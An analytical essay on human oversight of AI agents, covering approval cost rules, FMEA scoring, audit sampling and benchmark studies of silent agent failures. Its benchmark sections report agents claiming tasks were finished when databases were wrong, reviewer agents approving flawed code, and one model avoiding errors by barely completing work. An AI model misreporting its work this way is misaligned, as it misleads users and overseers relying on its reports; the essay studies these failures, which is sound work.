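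E(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j, and V(k) is the shortest expected time still needed once the user has confirmed step k. If each step succeeds with probability q, then P(no error) is q^(j−i) and P(first error at m) is q^(m−i−1) × (1 − q). An algorithm starts from the last step, where a check is compulsory, and works backward, choosing for each i the j with the lowest expected time. Checking more often adds confirmation time but shortens the search for an error and leaves less work to redo. The best spacing between checks therefore increases as the steps become more reliable.

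Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each step succeeded 87.5% to 93% of the time. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, where the schedule reduced the time by about 29%. It reduced the time by about 2% when the error came mid-task and added 4.5% when it came late. The cost rule predicts this, because an early error can spoil more of the remaining steps. The success rates were based on 2025 agents, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

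The model only partly covers silent failures. An error can go unnoticed between checks, but the user always recognises it at the next one, so h = 1, and no error outlasts the task. In practice, the first eight participants failed to identify an error in 5 of their 40 trials. The model also counts only time, so it has no equivalent of L. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and that high-stakes actions might need a compulsory check however accurate the agent seems.

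### Scores instead of dollars

Harm is often hard to price. Deming thought that no dollar value could capture a customer's unhappiness and the business lost as a result. Engineers commonly use scores instead. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Boston and colleagues adapted for agents, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A detection score of 10 means that existing controls will almost certainly miss the failure.

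The team traditionally multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first.

Suppose a team scores the table deletion 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, and the payment terms 3, 4 and 9. Multiplying the scores gives 36 for the deletion and 108 for the payment terms, so the payment terms seem three times as urgent. But in the invented dollar figures, the deletion has the higher expected loss, at $200 against $120.

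The order reverses because the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distances between them. Occurrence scores of 4 and 2 differ by a factor of 2, but the actual error rates, 2% and 0.1%, differ by a factor of 20. Severity scores of 9 and 3 differ by a factor of 3, but $200,000 is more than 30 times even the full $6,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication isn't defined on such scales. A review of quality checks in radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), adds that statements like "twice the risk" and averages across raters also lack formal justification. It warns that the ranking can mislead most when severity is high and occurrence is low, as with the deletion.

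Better scales wouldn't entirely solve the problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* also asks whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Under the cost rule, early detection reduces the loss only if harm accrues over time, not if it happens all at once. A product of three scores can't make that distinction, because a good detection score always lowers the total. In a factory, detection often means catching a bad part before it reaches the next operation or the customer, so a good score does reflect a lower expected loss. For an agent's actions, this kind of detection is closer to the catch rate h than to the delay T. Anyone who borrows the method has to decide whether the score measures h or T.

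In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number, the product of three scores, with a table of action priorities (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its scores for severity, occurrence and detection in the table to find a priority of High, Medium or Low. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. Scores of 10, 6 and 2, in that order, have the same product (120) as scores of 2, 6 and 10, but the first set is High in the table and the second is Low. A High priority requires an improvement or a written justification.

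Under the old method, a severity of 9 or 10 already required attention whatever the product of the scores (Quality Digest, 2020). The table adds an interaction between the scores, so that detection matters a lot for severe failures and very little for mild ones. The deletion and the payment terms both come out Low, the deletion because it is rare and easy to detect. If the deletion's detection score rose from 2 to 7, it would be rated High. A failure with a severity of 2 or 3 never gets above Medium, however hard it is to detect.

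That seems sensible for car parts, but it could be too lenient for the payment terms. On the first day, the error costs $100, and a team might reasonably score it 3. By day 60, it has cost $6,000. The team would need to score severity as of the day somebody is likely to find the error, so the score would again depend on the detection delay.

The two methods disagree more often for some mixes of failures than for others. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 random score combinations, 249 of the 3,199 rated High had a product below 100, a commonly suggested cutoff, and 625 of the 4,725 rated Low had a product of 100 or more. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies FMEA to AI agents without scores. For each type of failure, the paper lists signals that could reveal the failure and controls that could limit it. The controls for unsafe actions include confirmation,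 narrow permissions and rollback. Those for fabricated or unsupported output include source checks and automatic validators. The cost rule often divides failures in a similar way.

### An unknown error rate

An office can usually estimate c, and perhaps r, but it rarely knows p. Published incidents don't help much because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they don't include denominators, such as how many tasks or tool calls the agents completed, so nobody can calculate rates from them.

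Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the agent's error rate as it works. The office starts with a Beta distribution, in effect an imaginary record of successes and failures, and adds each new result. Suppose the record starts with 98 successes and 2 failures, an estimated error rate of 2%. The agent then makes 900 updates without review, and 18 of them are wrong. If nobody notices the errors, the office counts all 900 as successes, and its estimate falls to 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. With h = 0.6, approval now appears to prevent only $7.20 in losses per update, so the office stops requiring it, even though it would still prevent $72.

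The remedy is to audit a random sample thoroughly, but this is expensive. With h = 0.6, approving the update breaks even at an error rate of about 0.56%. If n independent audits find no errors, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. The office would therefore need about 540 clean audits, or $10,800 at $20 each, before it could confidently drop approval for the update. The deletion breaks even at 0.02%, which would take 15,000 clean audits. Few offices delete that many tables, so a good track record can't justify dropping approval for deletions.

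### Errors that go together

The agent might make independent slips in 2% of the 400 payment-term records, giving about eight wrong records in every batch, or it might misread one source document in 2% of batches and get all 400 records wrong. Both average eight wrong records per batch, so the expected loss is the same, but the best way to review is different. Comparing three records with their contracts is nearly as good as comparing all 400 if the errors share a cause, but it reveals almost nothing about the other 397 if the errors are independent. Deming's all-or-none result assumes that inspecting one item gives no information about the next, so it fails when errors share a cause.

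A less obvious problem is that h and T may be related. Suppose half of all wrong updates are blatant. The reviewer catches every one, and without a review somebody would have noticed them after a day. The other half look plausible. They last 119 days, and the reviewer catches only 20%. The average catch rate is still 60% and the average delay is still 60 days, so the simple rule still gives $72. But the reviewer is mostly catching the cheap errors:

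0.02 × (0.5 × 1 × $100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × $11,900) = $24.80

Approval is now barely worth its $20 cost. I think the strongest objection to using approval against silent failures is that whatever makes an error hard to notice later may well make it hard to notice on the approval screen too.

A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate miss rates would overstate how much protection a second one adds.

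### Rare extreme losses

The rule uses an average loss, and for some actions that average depends almost entirely on events that nobody in the office has seen. Pan and colleagues say that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. In *It's time to be right*, a talk about agents' defects, the AWS engineer Brooker (2026) illustrated the spread of outcomes with a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so common in that distribution that it has no mean, and averaging more observations never settles on a stable figure. If losses followed this distribution, there would be no average loss L for the rule to use.

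Even a well-defined average can be hard to estimate from past losses. Suppose 999 in 1,000 wrong deletions cost $1,000 each and the other costs $199 million. The average is still about $200,000, so approval still prevents about $100 of expected loss per deletion. But a company that has had 100 wrong deletions has a 90% chance of never having had the $199 million one. It would then estimate L at $1,000, conclude that approval prevents only 50 cents of expected loss per deletion, and stop asking for approval.

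Approval may also be too weak for such losses even when it is worth its cost. With h = 0.5, half of the wrong deletions still go through, including half of the $199 million ones. A company that couldn't survive one of those should take the permission away from the agent or make the deletion recoverable. If the database kept deleted tables for 30 days, the loss would become permanent only if the mistake went undetected for more than 30 days. An alarm that goes off within a minute, which was worthless in the original case, would then prevent nearly all of the loss.

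## How often agents' errors go unnoticed in benchmarks

Researchers can use a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to count the silent errors that a company's own records miss, because they know the right outcome in advance.

Some of these benchmarks measure whether an agent notices when a tool gives it wrong information, such as an outdated payment term from a contract database. Others measure whether the agent's own mistakes look like finished work, as when it writes a wrong term into 400 records and reports success. An agent that questions odd inputs may still miss its own errors because it never rereads what it wrote.

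### When a tool returns wrong information

Kraishan describes an earlier study, *Tools Fail* (2024), in which Sun, Min and colleagues gave language models a deliberately faulty calculator. The models often accepted its wrong answers, though a short warning in the prompt helped. But those models only had to accept or reject a single output when asked, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to notice the problem unprompted while following a plan.

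Kraishan's own experiment tested this harder case. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking site. In each run with a fault, one tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. Three faults were loud (the timeout, the missing tool and the renamed parameter). The silent fault could shift a number, drop an item from a list or replace a field.

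Six models completed 1,920 trials, of which Kraishan analysed 1,694. In the other 226, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool. A separate AI model read each tool result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge wasn't told which trials contained a fault. It agreed with Kraishan in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

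| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Trial ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same point in the task.

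Even the 58.8% figure probably overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. If agents would have reported problems at that rate whatever the tool returned, they noticed the wrong value in only about 44% of the trials where they wouldn't have reported a problem anyway. The same correction gives 88% for the loud faults.

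An agent can react to an error message without knowing anything about the task. To notice a wrong value, it has to compare the value with something else, such as checking a fuel level against the size of the tank. Some wrong values may not contradict anything the agent has seen, so even a perfect agent might not notice 100% of them. The judge could only use what the agent wrote, so it counted a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

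Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act. Kraishan paired each with a non-reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek gap could be due to chance. The reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but were no better at reaching the right end state. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning makes agents less observant in general, but they give an office no reason to assume that a reasoning model will be more careful.

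Telling the agent to check its results didn't help either. Kraishan ran extra trials on the two Claude models with an added instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was what the agent expected. The models detected 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan tested only one instruction on one model family, so a more specific instruction might work better.

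However, the silent faults had little effect on the final state of the data. When a tool returned a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. The main reason is that the agent read the wrong value but didn't write it anywhere. The fault left the underlying data intact, so an agent might tell a user the wrong account balance while the account stayed correct.

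This reassurance wouldn't apply to an agent that copies a stale payment term into customer records. The reassurance may also depend on which tasks are tested. According to Kraishan, a study called ToolMaze used tasks with several possible routes through the tools and found that silent faults hurt recovery the most.

The most damaging fault in Kraishan's experiment was a loud one, the disappearance of a tool. Only 39.9% of trials with this fault reached the expected state, although agents noticed it as often as they noticed a timeout. How often agents noticed a fault was therefore a poor guide to how much harm it did.

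All six models are at least a year old, and newer ones may detect more errors. The benchmarks that measure agents' own mistakes include some newer models.

### When the agent's own work looks finished

The largest of these benchmarks is Thinkingbox, from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each one, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written company policy, and uses tools that read and change a database.

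When the agent finishes, a program compares the database with the correct final version. This end-state check tests what the system holds after an action, rather than what the agent says or which tools it called. The agent fails if it gets a required change wrong, misses one, or makes an extra one. Li and colleagues ran each workflow 20 times with each of 18 models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5%, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58.3% of the time.

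They then took 79,853 failed trials from 12 of the models and asked how many would have passed a weaker check:

- In 84.86%, the agent ended cleanly, which means it gave a final answer, marked the task as done and asked no further question.
- In 80.88%, it ended cleanly and had also made at least one tool call that changes data.
- In 67.24%, both of these were true and the last tool response contained no explicit error.

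So in about two thirds of the failures, the agent had changed something, seen no error at the end and declared the task done. The database was nevertheless wrong. In 78% of failed trials, at least one field held a wrong value. In 43%, the agent had made a change that nobody wanted, and in 25%, a required change was missing. (Some trials had more than one of these faults.)

These figures cover only failures, but someone who sees a run that looks finished needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which also depends on how many runs succeed. The same 12 models produced 41,827 successful trials. Even if all of those ended cleanly, 53,697 of the 95,524 clean-looking trials, or 56%, would be wrong.

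That figure is so high because the 12 models together failed nearly two thirds of their trials. Opus 5 fails about one third. If 67.24% of its failures also look clean, then about a quarter of its clean-looking trials are failures. That would still be far too many for an office to rely on the agent's own account of its work on tasks like these.

### Silent to the user but not in the logs

Many of these failures left evidence in the record of tool calls. Li and colleagues sorted the failed trials of 14 models by the most prominent sign of trouble in that record. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. The share was 96.4% for Opus 5 and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

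In one failed trial, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application asks for permission to make changes. The agent calls the tool that grants access, which returns an error because the employee already has access and the bank's policy requires a new request for a different level. The agent never recovers from the error. An engineer who read the log could see the error, but the employee sees only the conversation.

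Most failures in the benchmark would look like successes to a user who reads only the final message, but someone who reads every tool response and can tell which errors the agent recovered from would see signs of all but 3.6% of Opus 5's failures.

An alarm based on these errors would be hard to build, though. Opus 5 averaged 1.68 tool errors per trial while passing two thirds of its trials, so an alarm for every tool error would probably go off during many successful runs. The alarm would have to detect whether the agent had recovered. The errors may also be less useful as a warning than the sorting rule suggests, because it put a failed trial in this category whenever the trial contained an unrecovered error, even if something else had caused the failure.

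The failures most like the wrong payment terms are what Li and colleagues call wrong state updates. The agent changes some data and the log contains no unrecovered error, but the result is wrong. These failures made up 10.3% of all failures on average, but only about 2% for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Across 15 models, the share was 29.9% in car insurance and 3.5% in travel. An alarm based on logs that worked well for a travel company might therefore miss many of an insurer's errors.

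### Whether the same task fails again

The repeated trials also show how much a reviewer can learn from carefully inspecting one attempt. Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 workflows on all 20 attempts, failed 106 on all 20, and had mixed results on the other 160. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with an average success rate of 57.4%, had mixed results on 408.

If an office uses Opus 5 for the same workflow every day, a thorough check of one day's result is good evidence about the next day's. A correct result from Kimi K3 is much weaker evidence that the next one will be correct. Both models would probably be less consistent in practice, because real requests vary more than these repetitions, in which only the wording of the simulated user's replies changed.

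Thinkingbox also misses one kind of silent failure. For 477 of the workflows, the check covers only the database, so an agent that makes the right change but then tells the customer something false about it still passes.

### A false value that counts as true

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) traces one silent error in detail. A user who is back from leave asks an agent to turn off their automatic email reply. The agent, the Claude Code program running the model Kimi K3, finds two mail accounts, picks the active one and calls the right tool. But it sets the automatic reply to the text "False" instead of the logical value false. Software often treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stays on.

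The tool accepts the change without an error message, and the agent reports success, quoting the stored value and the time of the update as evidence. A person who looked up the record would probably be reassured too, because they would see "False" in the field. Only a check that distinguishes the text "False" from the logical value false would catch the mistake. If the tool had rejected text in that field, the failure would have been loud.

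Liu and colleagues describe this as the most dangerous kind of defect in practice, because the user is clearly told that the task succeeded and has no reason to check. That seems to confuse how hard a defect is to detect with how much harm it does. An unwanted automatic reply does little harm, and a colleague will probably mention it within days. The same mistake in a field that controls whether payments need a second signature would be just as silent and could be extremely expensive.

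In the second case, the agent has to check the contracts of three employees involved in a fraud investigation and file an alert listing anyone whose contract expires before 31 December 2025. It finds the right dates but treats 29 October as later than 31 December, so it leaves one person off the list. An omission like this is especially hard to notice because a reader of the alert can't tell that a name is missing.

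OfficePrism contains 420 tasks from seven business functions, such as finance and human resources. An agent passes only if both its answer and the final database are right. Liu and colleagues examined the 101 failures of one of the strongest systems, Kimi K3 running in an agent framework called DeepAgents. The published scores imply that in 27 of these, the answer was acceptable but the database was wrong. In the other 74, the answer was wrong, but the user might not notice that either, because a user who asks an agent to look something up usually doesn't know the answer.

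In 60% of the cases where the database was wrong, the agent had written to the wrong record or entered a wrong value. In 28% it never made the required change, and in 11% it made a redundant or duplicate change.

### Describing a change and making it

An agent may know what to do and still fail to do it. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between knowing and doing with 40 personal-assistant tasks on a computer with a real calendar, email, reminders and notes. In the normal version, the agent had to make changes in these applications, and a program checked the applications afterwards. In a second version, the agent only had to describe the changes in text.

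Agents scored higher on average when they only had to describe the changes than when they had to make them in the real applications. The difference, on a 100-point scale, was 6.93 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4.83 points for Qwen3.5-Plus. It was much larger in 7 of the 80 comparisons, where the agent failed to carry out the task in the real applications but scored about 77 points higher when it only had to describe the changes. An evaluation based only on the agent's text would count such a failed run as good.

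Liang and colleagues ran the normal version with 11 models. Of the runs that didn't pass, 95.4% involved missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to the applications. Most of those runs also had other faults, such as badly formatted output, so this doesn't mean that 95.4% of failures were silent.

### False reports of success

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents reported with what had happened. It tested six models on 28 workflows in Windows programs, many of them older business software that agents have to operate by looking at the screen and clicking. Several workflows involve patient records at dental practices and clinics. Each run began on a fresh virtual machine, and a program checked the result afterwards.

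There are four possible outcomes. In a valid success, the agent reports that it has finished and the result is right. In an invalid success, it reports that it has finished but the result is wrong. In a valid failure, the agent doesn't complete the task but leaves the records as they should be. In an invalid failure, it doesn't complete the task and leaves unwanted changes behind.

With instructions written by experts, the 168 runs came out as follows:

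| Model | Valid success | Invalid success | Valid failure | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| All six | 78 | 19 | 66 | 5 |

Opus 4.6 reported success 25 times and was wrong in 3 of them. Kimi K2.5 was wrong in 8 of its 20 reports of success. GPT-5.4 never left a wrong result, but it completed only one workflow. An agent can avoid silent failures by stopping whenever it is unsure. A company that cared only about avoiding them would therefore end up with an agent that does almost nothing.

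In one invalid success, the agent added a new patient to a dental practice's records and returned a plausible summary, but it had saved the wrong insurance number. The practice might not find out until an insurer rejected a claim. A valid failure would have been better, because someone could have run the task again.

The researchers repeated the test with instructions that an AI model had written from screen recordings of an expert. The valid successes of the three Claude models and Kimi K2.5 fell from 75 to 49, but their invalid successes stayed at 19, so the share of their success reports that were false rose from 20% to 28%. With one run per workflow, the exact numbers could easily have been different. But the comparison shows that a company can't estimate its silent errors from its loud ones, because the agents openly failed much more often while their invalid successes didn't change.

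### Code that passes its tests

Software has better automatic checks than most office work, but those checks also have gaps. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for security flaws in code that agents had written or repaired. They gave 150 security-related tasks to seven agent frameworks, the programs that organise a model's work, and obtained 1,030 usable results. Each result went through four levels of checking:

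1. Does the code follow the rules of the programming language?
2. Does it pass the available functional tests?
3. Does a standard scanner report a serious security flaw?
4. Does a scoring rule suggest that an attacker could exploit it, for example because outside input can reach a dangerous command?

Code that failed either of the first two levels was a loud failure. Code that passed both but raised a concern at the third or fourth was a possible silent failure. A manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 possible silent failures. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the agent had made a relevant but incomplete repair.

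In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent added a limit on the input's length and renamed some variables, but it left the dangerous call in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, often by keeping an unsafe call from the original code. In 52, it introduced a new flaw, such as a password written directly into the program. In the remaining 36, the code had a defence that an attacker could get around. These incomplete defences had the highest average exploitability score, and their flaws may also be harder for a reviewer to spot because the code visibly contains a security measure.

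Some of the frameworks included another AI agent as a reviewer, but it didn't stop the flaw in the confirmed cases. In one case, the planning agent left out a restriction on which files a user could request, and the coding agent followed the plan. The reviewing agent then approved the code because it did everything the plan required.

The study is better evidence of how flaws get past tests than of how often they do. Its 170 cases out of 1,030, or 17%, don't establish how often agents' code fails silently, because after the first round the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular flaws. All the frameworks also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 far behind current coding models.

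### Why the percentages can't be averaged

Even a single experiment can give very different percentages. The 19 invalid successes that Reintjes and colleagues found with expert instructions are:

- 11% of all 168 runs
- 20% of the 97 runs in which the agent reported success
- 21% of the 90 runs that weren't valid successes
- 79% of the 24 runs that ended with a wrong result or unwanted changes

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 20% is the relevant one for a manager who has just received a success report. The 79% suggests that when an agent leaves something wrong, it usually claims to have succeeded.

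The figures from different studies are even less comparable, because they also define a silent failure differently:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Wrong tool results that the agent didn't treat as a problem | 374 trials with a planted wrong value | 41% |
| Li and colleagues | Failures that ended cleanly after a change to the data, with no error in the last tool response | 79,853 failed trials | 67% |
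| Liu and colleagues | Failures with an acceptable answer and a wrong database | 101 failed tasks by one system | 27% |
| Reintjes and colleagues | False reports of success | 97 reports of success | 20% |
| Bai and colleagues | Security flaws in code that passed functional tests | 1,030 results on selected tasks | 17% |

These five numbers measure different things, so their average wouldn't describe any agent or office. Kraishan's 41% concerns the information an agent receives, while the others concern the work it produces. The 67% covers only failed trials, so multiplying it by the agent's failure rate gives the share of all trials that fail silently. For Opus 5, under the same assumption as before, that share is about 23%.

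These rates are for whole tasks, so they still differ from p, the approval rule's error rate for a single action. Opus 5 made an average of 3.59 data-changing calls per trial in Thinkingbox, and one bad call is enough to fail a trial, so the error rate per call is probably well below the failure rate per trial. Agents may also do better on routine office work, because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks difficult enough to distinguish between models.

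The percentages barely reflect how severe the failures were. In Thinkingbox, a duplicate support ticket and an unauthorised access permission both count as one failed trial. LegacyWorld gives a wrong insurance number the same weight as a wrong answer from a calculator. Bai and colleagues rated the severity of each flaw, but they included only silent failures, so their ratings can't show whether silent failures are worse than loud ones.

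The benchmarks also don't measure the detection delay. They can show that an agent's mistake produced no signal by the end of the run, but a run usually lasts only minutes. The user with the automatic reply might hear about the mistake the next day, while the wrong payment terms could go unnoticed until an audit. A benchmark's end-state check finds both errors immediately because the researchers have already written down the correct answer.

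## How long silent errors last in production

Outside a benchmark there is no answer key, so a silent error stays in a company's systems until a person or a check finds it. Meanwhile, people and programs use the wrong data in work that is otherwise correct. After the office agent sets 400 payment terms to 60 days, the invoicing program calculates due dates from them, the cash forecast uses those dates, and a clerk may copy a term into a contract renewal.

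### How a wrong record spreads

Wang, Meliou and Wu (2016), in *QFix*, follow one error through a small tax table. A new law sets the tax rate at 30% for incomes of $87,500 or more, and people just below that continue to owe 25%. Someone at an accounting firm swaps two digits and types $85,700. Three database commands then run:

1. The first applies the 30% rate to everyone who earns at least $85,700.
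2. The second adds a new person, who earns $87,000 and correctly owes 25%.
3. The third recalculates everyone's take-home pay as income minus tax.

| Income | Tax in the table | Correct tax | Pay in the table | Correct pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $86,000 | $25,800 | $21,500 | $60,200 | $64,500 |
| $86,500 | $25,950 | $21,625 | $60,550 | $64,875 |
| $87,000 (added later) | $21,750 | $21,750 | $65,250 | $65,250 |
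| $90,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 | $63,000 | $63,000 |

Only the first command contains a mistake, but the third carries it into a second column, so anyone who later corrects the tax by hand must also correct the pay. The second command makes the cause harder to find. With a correct record at $87,000, just above two wrong ones, the errors no longer look like the result of a threshold set too low. The new record also leaves a clue, because someone who earns $1,000 more now owes about $4,000 less, but a person would have to compare the two rows to notice it.

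Correcting individual errors can also hide their cause. A large US wireless provider told Wang and colleagues that its staff often set up corporate discounts incorrectly because the rules are so complicated. When a customer complains, the call centre corrects that customer's bill without looking for the cause. Customers who don't complain keep their wrong bills, and each correction removes an example that could have led someone to the faulty rule.

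The program QFix works backwards from such complaints. It takes a log of every change to the database, an earlier copy that the company trusts, and a list of known errors with their correct values. It looks for the smallest change to the logged commands that would have prevented all the known errors. In the tax example, it would change 85,700 to 87,500. Rerunning the corrected log also reveals errors that nobody has reported.

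This would be harder with the payment terms. QFix searches for wrong numbers in commands, and an agent that edits 400 records one at a time leaves 400 commands, each with a wrong number. The misreading that caused them would be recorded, if anywhere, in the log of the agent's session, so the office would need to have kept that log as well as the database log.

Automatic data cleaning offers limited help, because many wrong values look normal. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a data error, a mismatch between the database and the world, from an error indicator, a pattern that hints at one. Its example database contains an employee with a salary of −65,000 and a tax number that begins with 1 instead of 9. A simple rule catches the negative salary, but nothing in the row reveals the wrong tax number unless tax numbers include a check digit. An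 incorrect payment term of 60 days also looks normal.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar chain at Facebook, now Meta, that started in a processor. A program checked each compressed file's size before unpacking it and skipped any file whose size was zero. One core of one machine got certain powers wrong. For example, it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The program therefore treated some files as empty and skipped them, and another application later failed because it couldn't find them.

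By then the failure was loud, but it was far from its cause. The faulty machine's logs showed no errors. Engineers had to turn on logging across all the machines involved, trace the fault to one machine and then one core, and reduce 430,000 lines of low-level code to the 60 that reproduced it. Dixit and colleagues, whose tests found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, report that such errors can take months to debug. The engineers had one advantage over someone investigating an agent, because the core gave the same wrong answer to the same input every time. An agent may make a mistake once and then do the same task correctly.

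### How long companies take to notice

Even before agents were common, business users often found data errors before data teams did. Monte Carlo, which sells data-monitoring software, commissioned a poll of 200 data professionals in March 2023. Of those polled, 68% said they took four hours or more on average to detect a data incident, and 74% said that business users found problems first "all or most of the time".

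These figures are rough at best. The second was 47% in the previous year's poll, and a 27-point rise in one year is more likely due to the sample or the questions than to a change in how databases fail. Monte Carlo also has an interest in alarming results, and "four hours or more" could mean an afternoon or a year.

For AI systems specifically, Bajaj collected 36 public incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and company reports, and classed 19 of them as silent. The time to detection varied greatly with the type of failure:

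| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as an outdated search index | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift, such as an unannounced model update | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, such as a test that no longer reflects real use | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |

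The last row is 100% because Bajaj defines evaluation failures as silent. Excluding those failures, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

Bajaj also seems to apply the "silent" label more loosely than its definition, which requires a delay of weeks or months. Bajaj labels 8 of the 13 safety and compliance incidents silent, but half of the 13 came to light within 72 hours, so at least two of the silent ones must have too. In practice, the label seems to mean that a person found the problem without an alarm, however long that took. Bajaj assigned these labels alone. A second engineer checked a sample of 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure.

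The medians also hide extreme cases. Individually small errors in a ledger can ruin lives if an institution acts on them for long enough. Bajaj's examples include Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, which was conventional software rather than AI and produced false discrepancies in branch accounts from 1999 onward. The Post Office treated its output as the truth for years, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted.

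*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* covers far more incidents but doesn't measure how long failures went undetected. It sorts 695 public incidents into 12 overlapping failure modes. One of these, undetected failure, occurred in 152 incidents (22%). The share was 25% where a person took part in each step (114 of 453) and 16% where the agent worked more independently (38 of 242).

The incidents come from databases of news reports, and a journalist is much more likely to hear about a deleted database than about a wrong value that an agent wrote halfway through a long task. We therefore can't conclude from them that errors are easier to notice when agents work alone. The paper draws no conclusions from the size of such differences.

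One of the 38 shows how far an agent's error can spread before anyone finds it. Lovable, an AI tool that builds web applications, wrote an access check with reversed logic, so it locked out legitimate users and admitted people it should have blocked. The lockouts should have been a loud failure, but nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

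### Two months of failures in one system

Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent gives the most detailed account of how long errors go unnoticed. It covers 22 incidents from April to June 2026, with silent periods of 13 hours to 60 days.

The 13-hour incident began when the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Nothing available to the agent showed that the surrounding software reserved that name for a control file. If the file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a fixed code when nothing needed attention, and another component removed that code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user's messages got empty replies while every component worked as designed. The failure was silent mainly to the monitors, because a user who keeps getting empty replies can fairly easily tell that something is wrong.

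In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to it. The operating system also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. But Wu calls these 60 days an investigation, and describes testing and rejecting six explanations over several weeks. Someone evidently knew about the problem for part of that time, so the detection delay was shorter than 60 days, even though the cause remained unknown throughout.

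How long an error lasted depended less on the code's complexity than on whether anything checked the part that failed. Tests or the next run soon exposed ordinary bugs. The faults that lasted longest were in places no test covered, such as operating-system permissions, the way software was installed, and the monitoring itself. In one case, 67 automated checks ran empty commands for months and passed every time. Wu estimates that finding a silent failure typically took 10 to 100 times as long as fixing it.

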